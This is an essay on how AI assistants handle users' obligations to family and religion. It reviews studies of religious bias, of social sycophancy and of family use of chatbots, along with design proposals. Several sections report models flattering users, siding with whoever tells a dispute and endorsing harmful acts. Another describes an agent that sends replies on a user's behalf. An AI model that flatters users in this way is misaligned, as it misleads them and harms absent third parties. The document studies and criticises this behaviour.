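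The paper also contradicts itself on grief. Its abstract and discussion state that models bring up religion for abstract subjects, such as death and truth, and neglect it for practical ones, such as grief and marriage. But its results section puts grief among the themes with higher scores, and ethics and the meaning of life among those with lower scores. Brown (2026) nonetheless repeated the contrast in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, telling readers of the Canadian magazine *Broadview* that the gap was especially visible in cases of grief, marriage and addiction.

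Even with generous corrections, the models seldom raised religion unless the user did, though they could apparently tell where it was relevant. To build the pool, Wingate and colleagues had two models, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-5, search real conversations for questions that would be hard to answer well without religion or spirituality, and the two models found many.

Whether this counts as bias is debatable. A list of people to talk to suggests what counts as sensible help, and if it always runs from therapist to coach to mentor, a believer could reasonably feel that the assistant was designed for secular users. But believers already know they can pray, and an assistant that brings up religion unasked has to choose which religion and may irritate people who left one. Wingate and colleagues do not claim that the models are hostile to religion, and they don't want it in every answer. They suggest,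 among other things, that an assistant might ask whether the user would like guidance from a religious point of view.

The omission is most serious when religion is part of the user's reason. Suppose the eldest child's relatives speak of duty because they believe God commands people to honour their parents. A reply about care rotas and flight prices would miss what they mean, and perhaps what the eldest believes. But the eldest never mentions God in the prompt, and an assistant that guessed a religion from the family's country would be right about some users and offend others.

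### Changing religion

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, found that assistants are, if anything, friendlier to someone finding a faith than to someone losing one, which is not what we would expect if they were simply secular. They wrote to 20 models as a person who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. They tested every possible move between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which gave 14 × 13 = 182 questions and 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 then rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

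Israelsen and colleagues tested whether 20 models treat a move from one belief to another the same as the reverse move. None did so consistently. On average, the models were more supportive of joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths than of leaving them. They supported both adopting and leaving atheism and agnosticism, but supported leaving more. The odds that a model encouraged someone to leave were about twice as high for atheism as for Catholicism. The models were least favourable to Jehovah's Witnesses, and nearly every model discouraged joining them and encouraged leaving.

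Anthropic's models tended to discourage change of any kind, while the others tended to encourage it. When a Catholic felt drawn to Buddhism, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked whether they had explored Catholic contemplative traditions as thoroughly as ordinary Catholic practice, a question MacIntyre might also have asked. This result is surprising given the audit, in which an earlier Claude model had one of the two highest scores for individualism. Evidently a model can favour individual choice when a wife is deciding whether to keep her career, yet still press a Catholic to look harder at Catholicism.

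Buddhism looks evenly treated on average across the 20 assistants, but only because opposite biases cancel out. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it, while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and others disfavoured it. A user normally consults one assistant, so averages can hide the bias that user encounters.

Israelsen and colleagues are rightly careful not to call the asymmetries bias. Some religions do not seek converts, and some are much harder to leave than to join. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user about the Jehovah's Witnesses partly on the ground that former members report serious psychological harm from leaving. If that is accurate, a friend would mention it too, but a perfectly symmetrical answer would leave it out. However, the same reasoning could excuse nearly any prejudice, so each asymmetry has to be justified separately.

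The scoring seems sound, though the check on it was small. Six people from the research team rated 28 of the answers, and GPT-5.4's scores were within one point of theirs 88% of the time. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 20 models tested. The two religion studies share several researchers, most of them at Brigham Young University, so neither independently supports the other. But their findings are compatible, because an assistant may rarely mention religion until a user does, and then show no preference for unbelief.

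### From a country's average to one person

Suppose Jeripity Venkata had used Q38, the item on caring for parents, and found that 70% of people in the eldest child's country accept that duty. An assistant built to match local opinion would tell every eldest child to stay, including those who don't accept the duty. People who ask an assistant rather than an uncle may be the ones who already disagree with the uncle. Jeripity Venkata concedes that the audit measures how models behave, not what users from those countries want.

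Local opinion is also a poor standard because a country's average answer cannot show that a belief is correct. The same questionnaire includes an item on whether a man can ever be justified in beating his wife, and no decent developer would change an assistant's advice if the average drifted towards "yes". The average is still evidence of what a user probably believes, and an assistant that ignores it will make some clumsy guesses.

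Researchers can't tell whether advice is wrong for particular people without studying those people. They could recruit adults who face a real decision about their parents, ask beforehand which obligations they accept, and check whether the assistant's reply took those into account. A year later, they could ask both the users and the parents how things had turned out. None of the studies of family and religion did anything like this. Nearly all of them gave a model one short message from an invented user and stopped at its first reply, so the user could not add, for example, that they wanted to look after their parents.

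A lean towards personal choice could do harm even if the advice weren't wrong for any one user. Suppose many eldest children in a town asked the same assistant about taking a job abroad, and it gave each of them a slight, defensible nudge towards going. They might all be glad they went, but their parents would have fewer people to call on, and the festival that one of Jeripity Venkata's users was thinking of missing would be smaller each year.

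## What happens to other people when an assistant hears only one side?

Suppose the eldest child tells the younger sister about the job, and they quarrel. The sister says the eldest has always left the hard work to her. That night the eldest describes the quarrel to an assistant and asks whether the sister was being unfair. The eldest quotes her remark but doesn't know, and so doesn't mention, that she made three hospital trips that month. The assistant replies that the remark was manipulative and that anyone would feel hurt. In the morning the eldest sends her a colder message than they would have written the night before.

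The sister can't correct the story, because she doesn't know about the conversation. The story can be wrong even if nobody lies, since people leave out what they never noticed. A human friend would also hear only one side and would probably be kind about it, but the friend may have met the sister or run into her next week.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzes about 639,000 real conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, users asked what they should do in their personal lives, and 12% of those conversations were mainly about relationships. An automatic classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of all advice conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

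Claude was also sycophantic more often when users objected to what it told them (18%) than when they didn't (9%), and they objected most often in conversations about relationships. So if an assistant first suggests that the sister may be exhausted, and the eldest answers with ten more examples of her behaviour, the second reply is more likely to take the eldest's side, even though the assistant still hasn't heard from the sister.

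Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations of this kind. On a test built from real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. A Claude model graded the responses. The two models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from this training.

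### The same quarrel, told twice

Researchers can check whether a model sides with whoever is speaking by giving it both versions of a quarrel. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had cleared the poster in each case. Klem and Peters paired each post with a version told by the other party, and asked ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for a one-word verdict on each version.

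In one version of a pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A model judged that each of them, in their own version, was not in the wrong.

How often this happened depended on how the researchers accessed the model. DeepSeek cleared both tellers in 82.3% of disputes through its developer interface (API), but in 43.0% through its consumer chat page. ChatGPT's rate, by contrast, was 24 percentage points higher on the consumer page. When Klem and Peters also counted softened criticism, reassurance and acceptance of the user's framing, three of the four models were more sycophantic on the consumer page. Most researchers test models through the API, so published figures may understate how sycophantic the models are with ordinary users.

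But a model that clears both parties isn't always flattering them. The word "much-needed" appears only in the mother's version, and a fair-minded person who read just one version might clear whoever told it. Training a model to flatter less won't help if it has only the user's account. It would have to respond with a question about what the other person might say, which the one-word format didn't allow.

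Preference training makes the problem worse. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models accepted the asker's framing 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people, and offered emotional validation 76% of the time, compared with 22%. It also examined datasets that developers use for preference training and found that they reward such answers.

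### Fewer apologies

Several of the same researchers then tested how sycophantic replies affect the people who read them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. In March 2026, *Science* published a longer version under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 people.

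They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, three versions of Meta's Llama, two Mistral models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had blamed the author, the models sided with them 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

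The paper's best-known figure is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be an average of differences in percentage points, because a percentage increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design.

In the first two experiments, each participant imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse. Afterwards participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves. The table gives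 the difference between the sycophantic and critical conditions, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Situation | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

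Neither the tone of the reply nor the label made a significant difference to these two ratings. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a defence. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the AI more after reading them, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. If a company trains on ratings like these, it rewards sycophantic replies for satisfying the user and doesn't penalise them for making an apology less likely.

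As a possible explanation, Cheng and colleagues point out that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. The explanation is plausible, but the study's design partly guarantees this difference, since a model that has to explain why an action was wrong can hardly avoid mentioning whom it hurt.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, so the gap could come from flattery making people stubborn, from criticism making them contrite, or from both. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

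### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 American adults, run between January and April 2026. Every version of the AI used GPT-4o, including a neutral one that set out several perspectives without taking sides.

The first study (228 people) found that people want understanding and reassurance from those close to them much more than from AI. In the second (391 people), the sycophantic AI provided more of both than the neutral one. The third tested whether this affects the next conversation with a human. Each of 592 people described a personal problem, named someone they would normally discuss it with, and then talked to one of the two AIs. Those who got the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand, and were more inclined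 to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, at about a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation respectively.

In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI were asked to have 12 conversations with it, on subjects such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI felt nearly as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. Their satisfaction with their social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent just as much time with other people.

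In the last study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

A drop of 0.19 points is small, and three weeks is a short time in a family relationship. The AI also had no memory of earlier conversations. Many products now do, which could strengthen the effect. Nobody asked the participants' friends and relatives whether they noticed a difference.

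In a footnote, Ibrahim and colleagues describe another experiment, with 1,099 participants. They had suspected that discussing a conflict with a sycophantic AI would make people think worse of the other person, but one conversation neither increased blame nor reduced perspective-taking, compared with a neutral AI. So there is good evidence that people apologise more readily after criticism than after flattery, but much less that flattery does more harm than neutral advice. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so flattery and neutral advice may be hard to tell apart in practice.

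### A mother, her son and ChatGPT

All these participants were American, and most of them talked to an AI that researchers had set up for them. In *Who Guides Whom?*, Biswas, Tuhin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 38 adults from Muslim families across Bangladesh about what they already did at home. The interviews took place between May and August 2026 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

One mother said she takes every problem to ChatGPT. When a teacher told her that her son was inattentive and mumbled to himself in class, ChatGPT suggested that she spend more time with him, talk to him and tell him stories. She did this for "quite a few days" and reported that he now mumbles much less. The boy had no part in the conversation with ChatGPT, but it changed how his mother treated him. Biswas and colleagues call AI in this role a "relational intermediary".

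Her case qualifies the experiments' findings, because ChatGPT heard only her side but still asked more of her and told her to talk to the absent person. It still couldn't ask the boy why he mumbled, and it might have missed a hearing problem or a bully in the next seat.

Another mother had set up her children's AI to respond critically and sound professional, because she worried that they would come to depend on it emotionally. More than half the Americans who could choose an AI for themselves preferred the one that agreed with them, but this mother, choosing for her children, did the opposite. Her children might have disagreed, but the study did not interview children.

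Biswas and colleagues found that authority in these families depended on the subject. When a father received a call about a supposed refund for his pilgrimage to Mecca, he phoned his daughter, who recognised the scam. Older relatives often remained the guides on religion and family matters, though not because anyone obeyed them automatically. One young man objected to the way his mother travelled to a religious study group and showed her an online video of a preacher who said that women should not travel like that without a close male relative. She replied that the preacher was wrong, and she still wanted to go.

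The interviews also show what one account can leave out. A mother recalled that her girls were free to go anywhere as long as they said where. Her youngest daughter, interviewed separately, said that her parents "did not let me go anywhere". They had kept her out of school sports because the sun would spoil her fair skin and her chances of marriage. An assistant that heard from only one of these women would have based its advice on an account that the other contradicted.

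Interviews often turn up things that experimenters hadn't thought to test, such as a parent making an AI less agreeable, but they can't show how common those things are. Biswas and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and referrals, and nearly half their participants were under 25. The interviews also can't establish that ChatGPT's advice worked, because only the boy's mother described the change, and he may have settled down anyway.

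### When the assistant writes the reply

Advice leaves the user time to reconsider before acting, but an assistant that answers messages and makes bookings can remove that time. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025), a philosophical paper with no experiments, argues that such an assistant helps to maintain the user's "contextual sphere", the surroundings and relationships in which a person acts.

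A human secretary does this too, but has a separate life and point of view. They argue that an AI assistant has no such position and responds from "within" the user's perspective. They borrow Sartre's idea that people learn who they are partly by being seen from outside, sometimes with shame. They also note that Gabriel and colleagues wanted an assistant to avoid surprising its user, which suggests that it should do what the user would or could have done anyway.

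The sister might write on Saturday to ask for help. The eldest has turned down her last four requests, so the assistant sends a friendly refusal. It has correctly predicted what the eldest would have done. But if the eldest had read the message, they might have noticed that she had never asked twice in one week before. The sister believes that the eldest read it and said no. She might well share Schiller and colleagues' question of whether people will take responsibility for actions like this or blame the machine.

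Their claim that an assistant has no outside view is too strong, though. A model has learned from the writing of many people, including tired younger sisters, and can describe how a refusal might look to one. An assistant with access to the eldest's messages may also know about the hospital trips if the sister ever mentioned them, so it could have more of her side than a chatbot does. But it would be reading her words on the eldest's behalf, and unless the siblings shared the assistant, she could not add anything or correct a misunderstanding.

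### Is this a communitarian complaint?

If someone feels they have talked enough after an evening with an agreeable AI, they may miss some of the conversation and struggle with others through which Taylor thought people work out who they are. The eldest might have learned something from their sister's anger about what kind of sibling they had been. The evidence supports Taylor on this point, though the effects are small.

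A liberal can object to the same reply without accepting Taylor's view of the self. A reply that confirms a mistake about the sister makes the mistake harder to correct, which would trouble Kymlicka too. The sister also has plans of her own, and she deserves a fair hearing whether or not being her sibling is part of who the eldest is. A landlord or a colleague would deserve one too.

The experiments give little reason to think that constitutive attachments are a special case. In the third study by Ibrahim and colleagues, how close people felt to their confidant made no significant difference to the results. That isn't decisive, since the ties Sandel describes can outlast closeness. But nobody has yet shown that one-sided advice damages these ties differently from other ties.

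Eliminating sycophancy would not settle the argument between liberals and communitarians. An assistant could present the sister's case very well, including the hospital trips, and then say, "Only you can decide how much this matters to you." That would make her claim one more consideration, which the eldest could give any weight, including none. A liberal may accept this when the question is whether to emigrate, because that is the eldest's decision. But it is a poor answer when the question is who will care for the parents, because the eldest cannot decide alone how the sister spends her weekends.

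Biswas and colleagues propose a "relational handoff" for family questions, in which the AI explains what it is unsure of, offers other ways to see the situation, and returns the question to the people involved instead of giving a verdict. They also want family technology to limit each person's authority to a particular subject, with separate permissions for advising, checking and deciding. Someone trusted to check a suspicious link, for example, could not read a relative's messages. Any restriction should be explained and open to revision as circumstances change.

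In the eldest's family, this would give the sister's opinion extra weight on what care the parents need, because she provides it, but no veto over the job. The siblings could agree on how to divide the work for six months and then review it. These proposals come from interviews, and the study did not test them.

Handing a question back to a family also depends on whether the family can discuss it. The daughter whose parents kept her out of sports was in about seventh grade at the time, and returning the question to "the people involved" would have meant returning it to the parents who made the rule. A girl in her position might reasonably want an outsider to hear only her side first.

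## How could an assistant take a user's obligations into account?

Referring a family question back to the family will not suit everyone, and the assistant still has to say something in the meantime. How useful its answer can be depends on how it learns what the user owes, and to whom. Developers and researchers have tried or proposed several designs for this, which an assistant could combine.

| Design | What it needs to know | How it fails |
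|---|---|---|
| Respond only to ties the user mentions | What the user typed | Misses people the user forgot or took for granted |
| Ask about ties | Which questions matter for this decision | Annoys people, and relies on their answers |
| Infer ties from country, language or religion | What similar people usually believe | Gives the user someone else's duties |
| Remember past commitments | What the user said before, and whether it still holds | Holds people to a stray remark, or lets them drop a promise |
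| Follow norms for the assistant's role | What a good assistant should do for anyone | Leaves whoever writes the norms to decide how much relatives matter |
| Represent values in richer terms | The user's reasons and how they fit together | Rewrites reasons to fit the format |
| Serve several people at once | Each person's side, and what it may repeat | Favours the larger or louder side, while others hold back |

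### What the user leaves out

An assistant that waits for users to bring up their obligations assumes nothing about them. This works tolerably well for the eldest child, who mentions the parents straight away. But if the eldest had asked only whether the salary was good for that city, the assistant would discuss rents and tax, and the parents would never come up. People may even be most likely to leave out the obligations that shape their lives most. Someone who has driven their mother to a clinic every Thursday for six years may not think of it as something the assistant needs to know.

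An assistant could learn about a user's obligations by asking one question, such as "Does anyone depend on you here?" Asking it before every recipe would annoy users, so the developer has to decide which decisions call for it. The wording also matters, since "What do you owe your parents?" presumes a debt that "Who else will this affect?" does not.

An assistant could infer a user's duties instead of asking about them. For example, it might assume from where the user lives that an eldest child accepts a duty to stay. But people who reject that duty may be more likely to ask the assistant about it. If 70% of the country accepts the duty and those who reject it are three times as likely to ask, the assumption is wrong for about 56% of the users who ask. Jeripity Venkata suspects that models treat Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype, which is unproven but would be an example of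 the same risk.

A developer could still use such cues to decide what the assistant asks. If a country's customs make care for parents a likely concern, the assistant can ask the user whether it applies.

### Past promises and future selves

An assistant with a memory can rely on what a user said before. Suppose the eldest told it two years ago, "I will never leave my parents to strangers", and now says they no longer think that way. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. A personalised adviser can "drop anchor" and hold users to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever they now believe or aspire to. Lang thinks neither works as a blanket rule.

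Lang imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they wish to be, and gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap. When a user rejects that advice as untrue to who they are, Lang sees three possible explanations: the adviser may have misread them from the start, they may have really changed, or they may still hold the value and be making excuses because living up to it is hard. "I never thought that" suggests a misreading and "I no longer think that" suggests a change, but an excuse can sound like either. Lang concedes that telling an excuse from a real change can seem "almost hopeless".

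Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", in which adviser and user owe each other reasons. The adviser asks what has changed and explains any doubts it has. A sudden, large change with no obvious cause needs more explaining than a small one. The adviser may decline to revise its picture of the user, but it never vetoes what they do. By default it supports the values the user has endorsed after thinking them over, though the user can challenge those values. He allows this because of Huckleberry Finn, who believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery but helps him anyway. An adviser that held Huck to his considered values would have urged him to turn Jim in.

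Co-reasoning would improve on the weighted sum, which favored leaving once the exhausted eldest child's concern for their parents had fallen by half. Lang's adviser would first try to find out whether the eldest had changed their mind or needed rest.

However, the adviser works only with the user's own values, past or future. To the objection that this is solipsistic, Lang replies that someone who aspires to be a more loving spouse or father is unlikely to spend less time with his family as a result. That seems right, but he also allows that someone who aspires to radical self-reliance might become more closed off, and he blames the aspiration rather than the adviser. So the parents can count on this adviser only if their child wants to be a good son or daughter. Its advice is a prediction of what users would tell themselves if they were more like the person they wish to be, not a claim about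 what anyone ought to do.

Suppose the eldest promised the younger sister to take over the hospital trips in spring. The sister can release the eldest from that promise, but a new aspiration cannot. An assistant that records the promise only as evidence of the eldest's values omits the most important fact, which is who can release the eldest from it.

### The job of an assistant

A solicitor drawing up a will asks about dependants whether or not the client is fond of them, because the job requires it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should likewise build assistants to meet the standards of a role rather than anyone's preferences.

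Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences make a poor target because they change over time, adapt to hardship and depend on other people. A developer can account for other people by including their preferences in the user's, as the weight w did for the parents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a partial solution because it cannot show whether the influence is good. A daughter may want to stay at home out of love, or because relatives have told her since childhood that girls don't leave, and the weight could be the same in both cases. The assistant therefore needs something other than preferences to determine which of her wishes it should serve.

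They also think companies already train assistants for a role without describing it that way. A rater who picks the more truthful of two replies is applying the company's standard and may not personally prefer that reply. On this view, ratings are evidence about what good assistance is. This is a fair description of what companies intend, but research on sycophancy suggests that raters' own preferences still affect their ratings.

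Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest four marks of a good assistant:

- It does not presume to know what a person values, or that a preference from one setting carries over to another.
- It recognises that some choices are hard, helps the person understand them, and stays agnostic about which option is best.
- It respects the values behind a request and lets them develop without manipulating them.
- It respects other people's values too. It might talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and would refuse to do the harm itself.

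An assistant with the first two marks would not tell the eldest whether to go or stay. The fourth mark protects the parents less than it seems to, because emigrating is not an attack on anyone, and the parents could lose a great deal even if the assistant had not helped to harm them. A more specific norm, such as asking about dependants before helping to plan a move abroad, would protect them more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate such norms, but the company will write them until somebody organises that negotiation.

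### Where relationships come first

These four marks concern one person's autonomy much more than what people owe each other. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) give relationships more weight. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also help people flourish. They write that the user is "not an atomized unit of preference", and that a person's flourishing is hard to separate from their family's. They point to Confucian traditions, which emphasise harmony, obligations within relationships and moral self-cultivation within a hierarchy, whereas existentialists emphasise that people author their own lives. Because family obligation means different things in different societies, Laukkonen and colleagues do not want one doctrine built into every assistant.

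They would let users choose whether an assistant simply follows instructions or also remembers their long-term goals and resists requests that conflict with them. They call the second option "consented guidance", as distinct from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. The eldest could say in January, "Remind me why I stayed when I'm too tired to remember", and the assistant would have permission to do so in June.

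This works well for a commitment the eldest has made, but less well for a duty only the relatives recognise. Laukkonen and colleagues want individuals and communities to keep control over what the system pursues, but they leave open who has the right to define flourishing when the two disagree. They also say that current tests of flourishing mostly score single answers, so they reveal little about how such an assistant would affect someone over several years.

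In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) base their account of trust in AI on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are persons through their relationships with others. They argue that trust is a moral relationship between the people who build a system and those who live with it, and that no product can earn it just by meeting a checklist. Instead of the medical ethics principle of respect for autonomy, they prefer "respect for persons", which covers communal ties as well as individual choices and protects people's dignity even if their ability to reason is limited. They also want communities to vet AI systems and give collective consent in addition to individual consent.

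Amugongo and colleagues illustrate these principles with AI for prescribing antibiotics and for education, and do not discuss family advice. Respect for persons is easy to apply there. If the eldest's father had dementia, he could not weigh the options or argue his case, and an assistant concerned only with autonomy might overlook him. Collective consent is harder to apply. A village can reasonably vet a clinic's software, but if the eldest needed relatives' consent before accepting a job, they would have a veto over the eldest's life, which Amugongo and colleagues do not propose.

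### Recording reasons as well as rankings

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) ask how software should record what people care about. Both papers object that a preference ranking hides people's motives, such as ambition or social pressure, but they are not independent support for each other because Zhi-Xuan worked on both. The weakness of written principles, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec, is that they can be too vague to apply. For example, "Be helpful" doesn't settle whether a model should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

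One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which specify what can count as a value or a norm but not which ones people should hold. Its proponents compare this to a grammar, which constrains sentences without deciding what anyone says. One version defines values as criteria people use in choosing that "are not merely instrumental". Being patient with a confused parent could qualify, but acquiring wealth would not, because people want money for the sake of something else. Norms need a different test, such as whether a community practises them.

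The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method from a team led by their co-author Oliver Klingefjord. It draws on Taylor and on Ruth Chang, a philosopher known for her work on hard choices. A chatbot interviews people about what they would pay attention to in deciding a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with a reply like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection attended to things such as whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser, and software assembles these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and the result fair, even if their own value did not win.

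The method is built on the same view as Taylor's, that people can give reasons for what they value and can come to see an earlier value as mistaken. But its "not merely instrumental" test is looser than his strong evaluation, because it would also admit a love of swimming in the sea, which is only weak evaluation.

The Bible example raises a more serious problem. A person who believes that God forbids abortion has a reason that does not depend on what they pay attention to. The interview turned that reason into advice about mentors, which more people could accept but which no longer mentioned a commandment. Perhaps that was what those participants cared about all along. But if the eldest's relatives cite the commandment to honour one's parents, an assistant using this method might turn it into "staying connected with family" and lose what they meant.

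Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working implementations. A thick record of the eldest's obligation might include who has a claim on them, what for and why, who else could meet it, and who could release them from it. For example, the parents need regular help, a carer could provide some of it, and the parents could excuse their child from the rest if they mean what they say. An assistant could use such a record, but not a weight of 1.25, to work out what should change if the father recovered or a sibling moved closer.

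### A family in one chat

So far, the parents and the sister have had no chance to speak for themselves. Most assistants make it awkward to include them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) explains that standard chat software gives human input a single "user" role.

Companies began to offer alternatives in the autumn of 2026. Google relaunched its assistant CC for households in September. *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) presents it as a way to spend less time on logistics. *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that CC has its own Google account, with which up to six people can share calendars, tasks and meal plans. Wabi, a messaging app with a shared assistant in every chat, opened to the public on 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant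 for Group Chats*. A Chinese column, 字母榜's *AI进不了相亲相爱一家人，怎么办？* (2026), reports that parents and children can vote on a plan Wabi's AI has drafted or change its dates, and that the AI in each chat reads only that chat. The column also complains that users still can't add WeChat's own assistant to their family groups.

A shared calendar could help the eldest's family more than a philosophical conversation would, because the eldest might see for the first time how often the sister drives to the hospital. Voting is less suited to dividing care than to choosing a restaurant, since three siblings who live far away could vote that the fourth should do the driving.

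An assistant in a group chat may also be working for only one member. In *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for privacy in group conversations, the model belongs to one "owner" and has memories of that person's dealings with the others. The parents might think such an assistant works for the whole family when it works only for the eldest. The start-up Instinct says its agent, which can join chats with people who have no account, will not share a user's information or act for them without explicit permission, as reported in 商傳媒's *Instinct推AI聊天幫手 群組協作免帳號提升便利* (2026).

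No one seems to have published a test of how any of these products handles a family that disagrees about a duty. Research on conflicting instructions has looked at workplaces. In one task from *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it, and the model is meant to follow the person with more authority. A family, however, may be arguing about who has the authority. *GroupGPT* (2026), a system for group chats, lets the assistant choose between making a suggestion, adding background information and staying silent. Staying silent may often be best while two siblings are arguing.

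The assistant could try adding up what everyone wants. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, gives this idea some support. Suppose the preferences of each person and of the AI are consistent enough to express as utilities, everyone holds the same beliefs, and the AI prefers whatever they all prefer. Its ranking must then follow a weighted sum of theirs:

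U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

With equal weights, adding the younger sister to the earlier sum changes the result from going to staying. The theorem doesn't determine who should be in the chat.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone can compare people's utilities so neatly. They prefer that people negotiate terms each can accept, and they allow that those most affected might sometimes deserve extra weight or a veto. In this family, the sister might have the right to refuse extra weekends, whatever the total utility.

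People also speak differently when others are present. The parents may not admit in front of their children that they can't manage the stairs, and the eldest may not admit to wanting to go. An assistant could talk to each of them privately first, but it would then know things it could not repeat.

### Three replies to the eldest child

A reply that only serves the choice might read:

> Either option is reasonable, and it's your life. You could score each one for salary, career, cost of living, friends and closeness to your parents, and see which total feels right. If you lean towards going, I can help you compare carers near your parents and plan regular visits.

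This reply addresses very little of what the communitarians claimed. It allows for the fact that people care about their parents, which economists already accept, but it treats that care as one preference on a list, and Sandel argues against seeing attachments that way. It may still be just what someone needs if they have already worked out what they owe.

Another reply asks what the user believes they owe:

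> It may help to separate what you want from what you think you owe. Your relatives say the eldest must stay. Do you believe that, and why? Have you promised anyone anything? What have you seen that makes you doubt your parents when they say they'll be fine? I've heard only your side, so could you ask your siblings what help they can give before you decide?

This reply leaves room for Sandel's constitutive attachment without assuming that the user has one. The opening sentence invites what Taylor called strong evaluation, and the last sentence sends the eldest back to people with whom, in Taylor's view, they work out who they are. Asking why the eldest must stay treats the family's tradition the way MacIntyre treated traditions, as an argument with reasons behind it. But the reply does not say that being the eldest creates a duty whatever the user thinks, so it only partly satisfies MacIntyre.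 It also asks five questions of someone who may be worn out.

The last tells the user their duty:

> You are the eldest, your parents are struggling, and your siblings can't manage alone. Your parents say they'll be fine because they don't want to be a burden. They cared for you when you couldn't care for yourself. Turn the job down and tell your family they can count on you.

In this reply, the role binds the eldest whether or not they identify with it, as MacIntyre thought roles could, and wanting the job does not make it right to take it, which Taylor would accept. But the assistant treats the relatives' side of the argument as the whole tradition, and Sandel denied that a view becomes right because a community holds it. The assistant also states things it can't know, such as why the parents say they will be fine and whether they were good parents. It could just as confidently tell the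 eldest that respecting their parents means taking them at their word and going.

### Does asking turn a duty back into a preference?

A critic could say that the reply with the questions only appears to take obligations seriously. The assistant asks what the eldest *believes* they owe and will presumably work with the answer. If the eldest says "nothing", the parents no longer count, just as they wouldn't in a calculation where the eldest gave them no weight.

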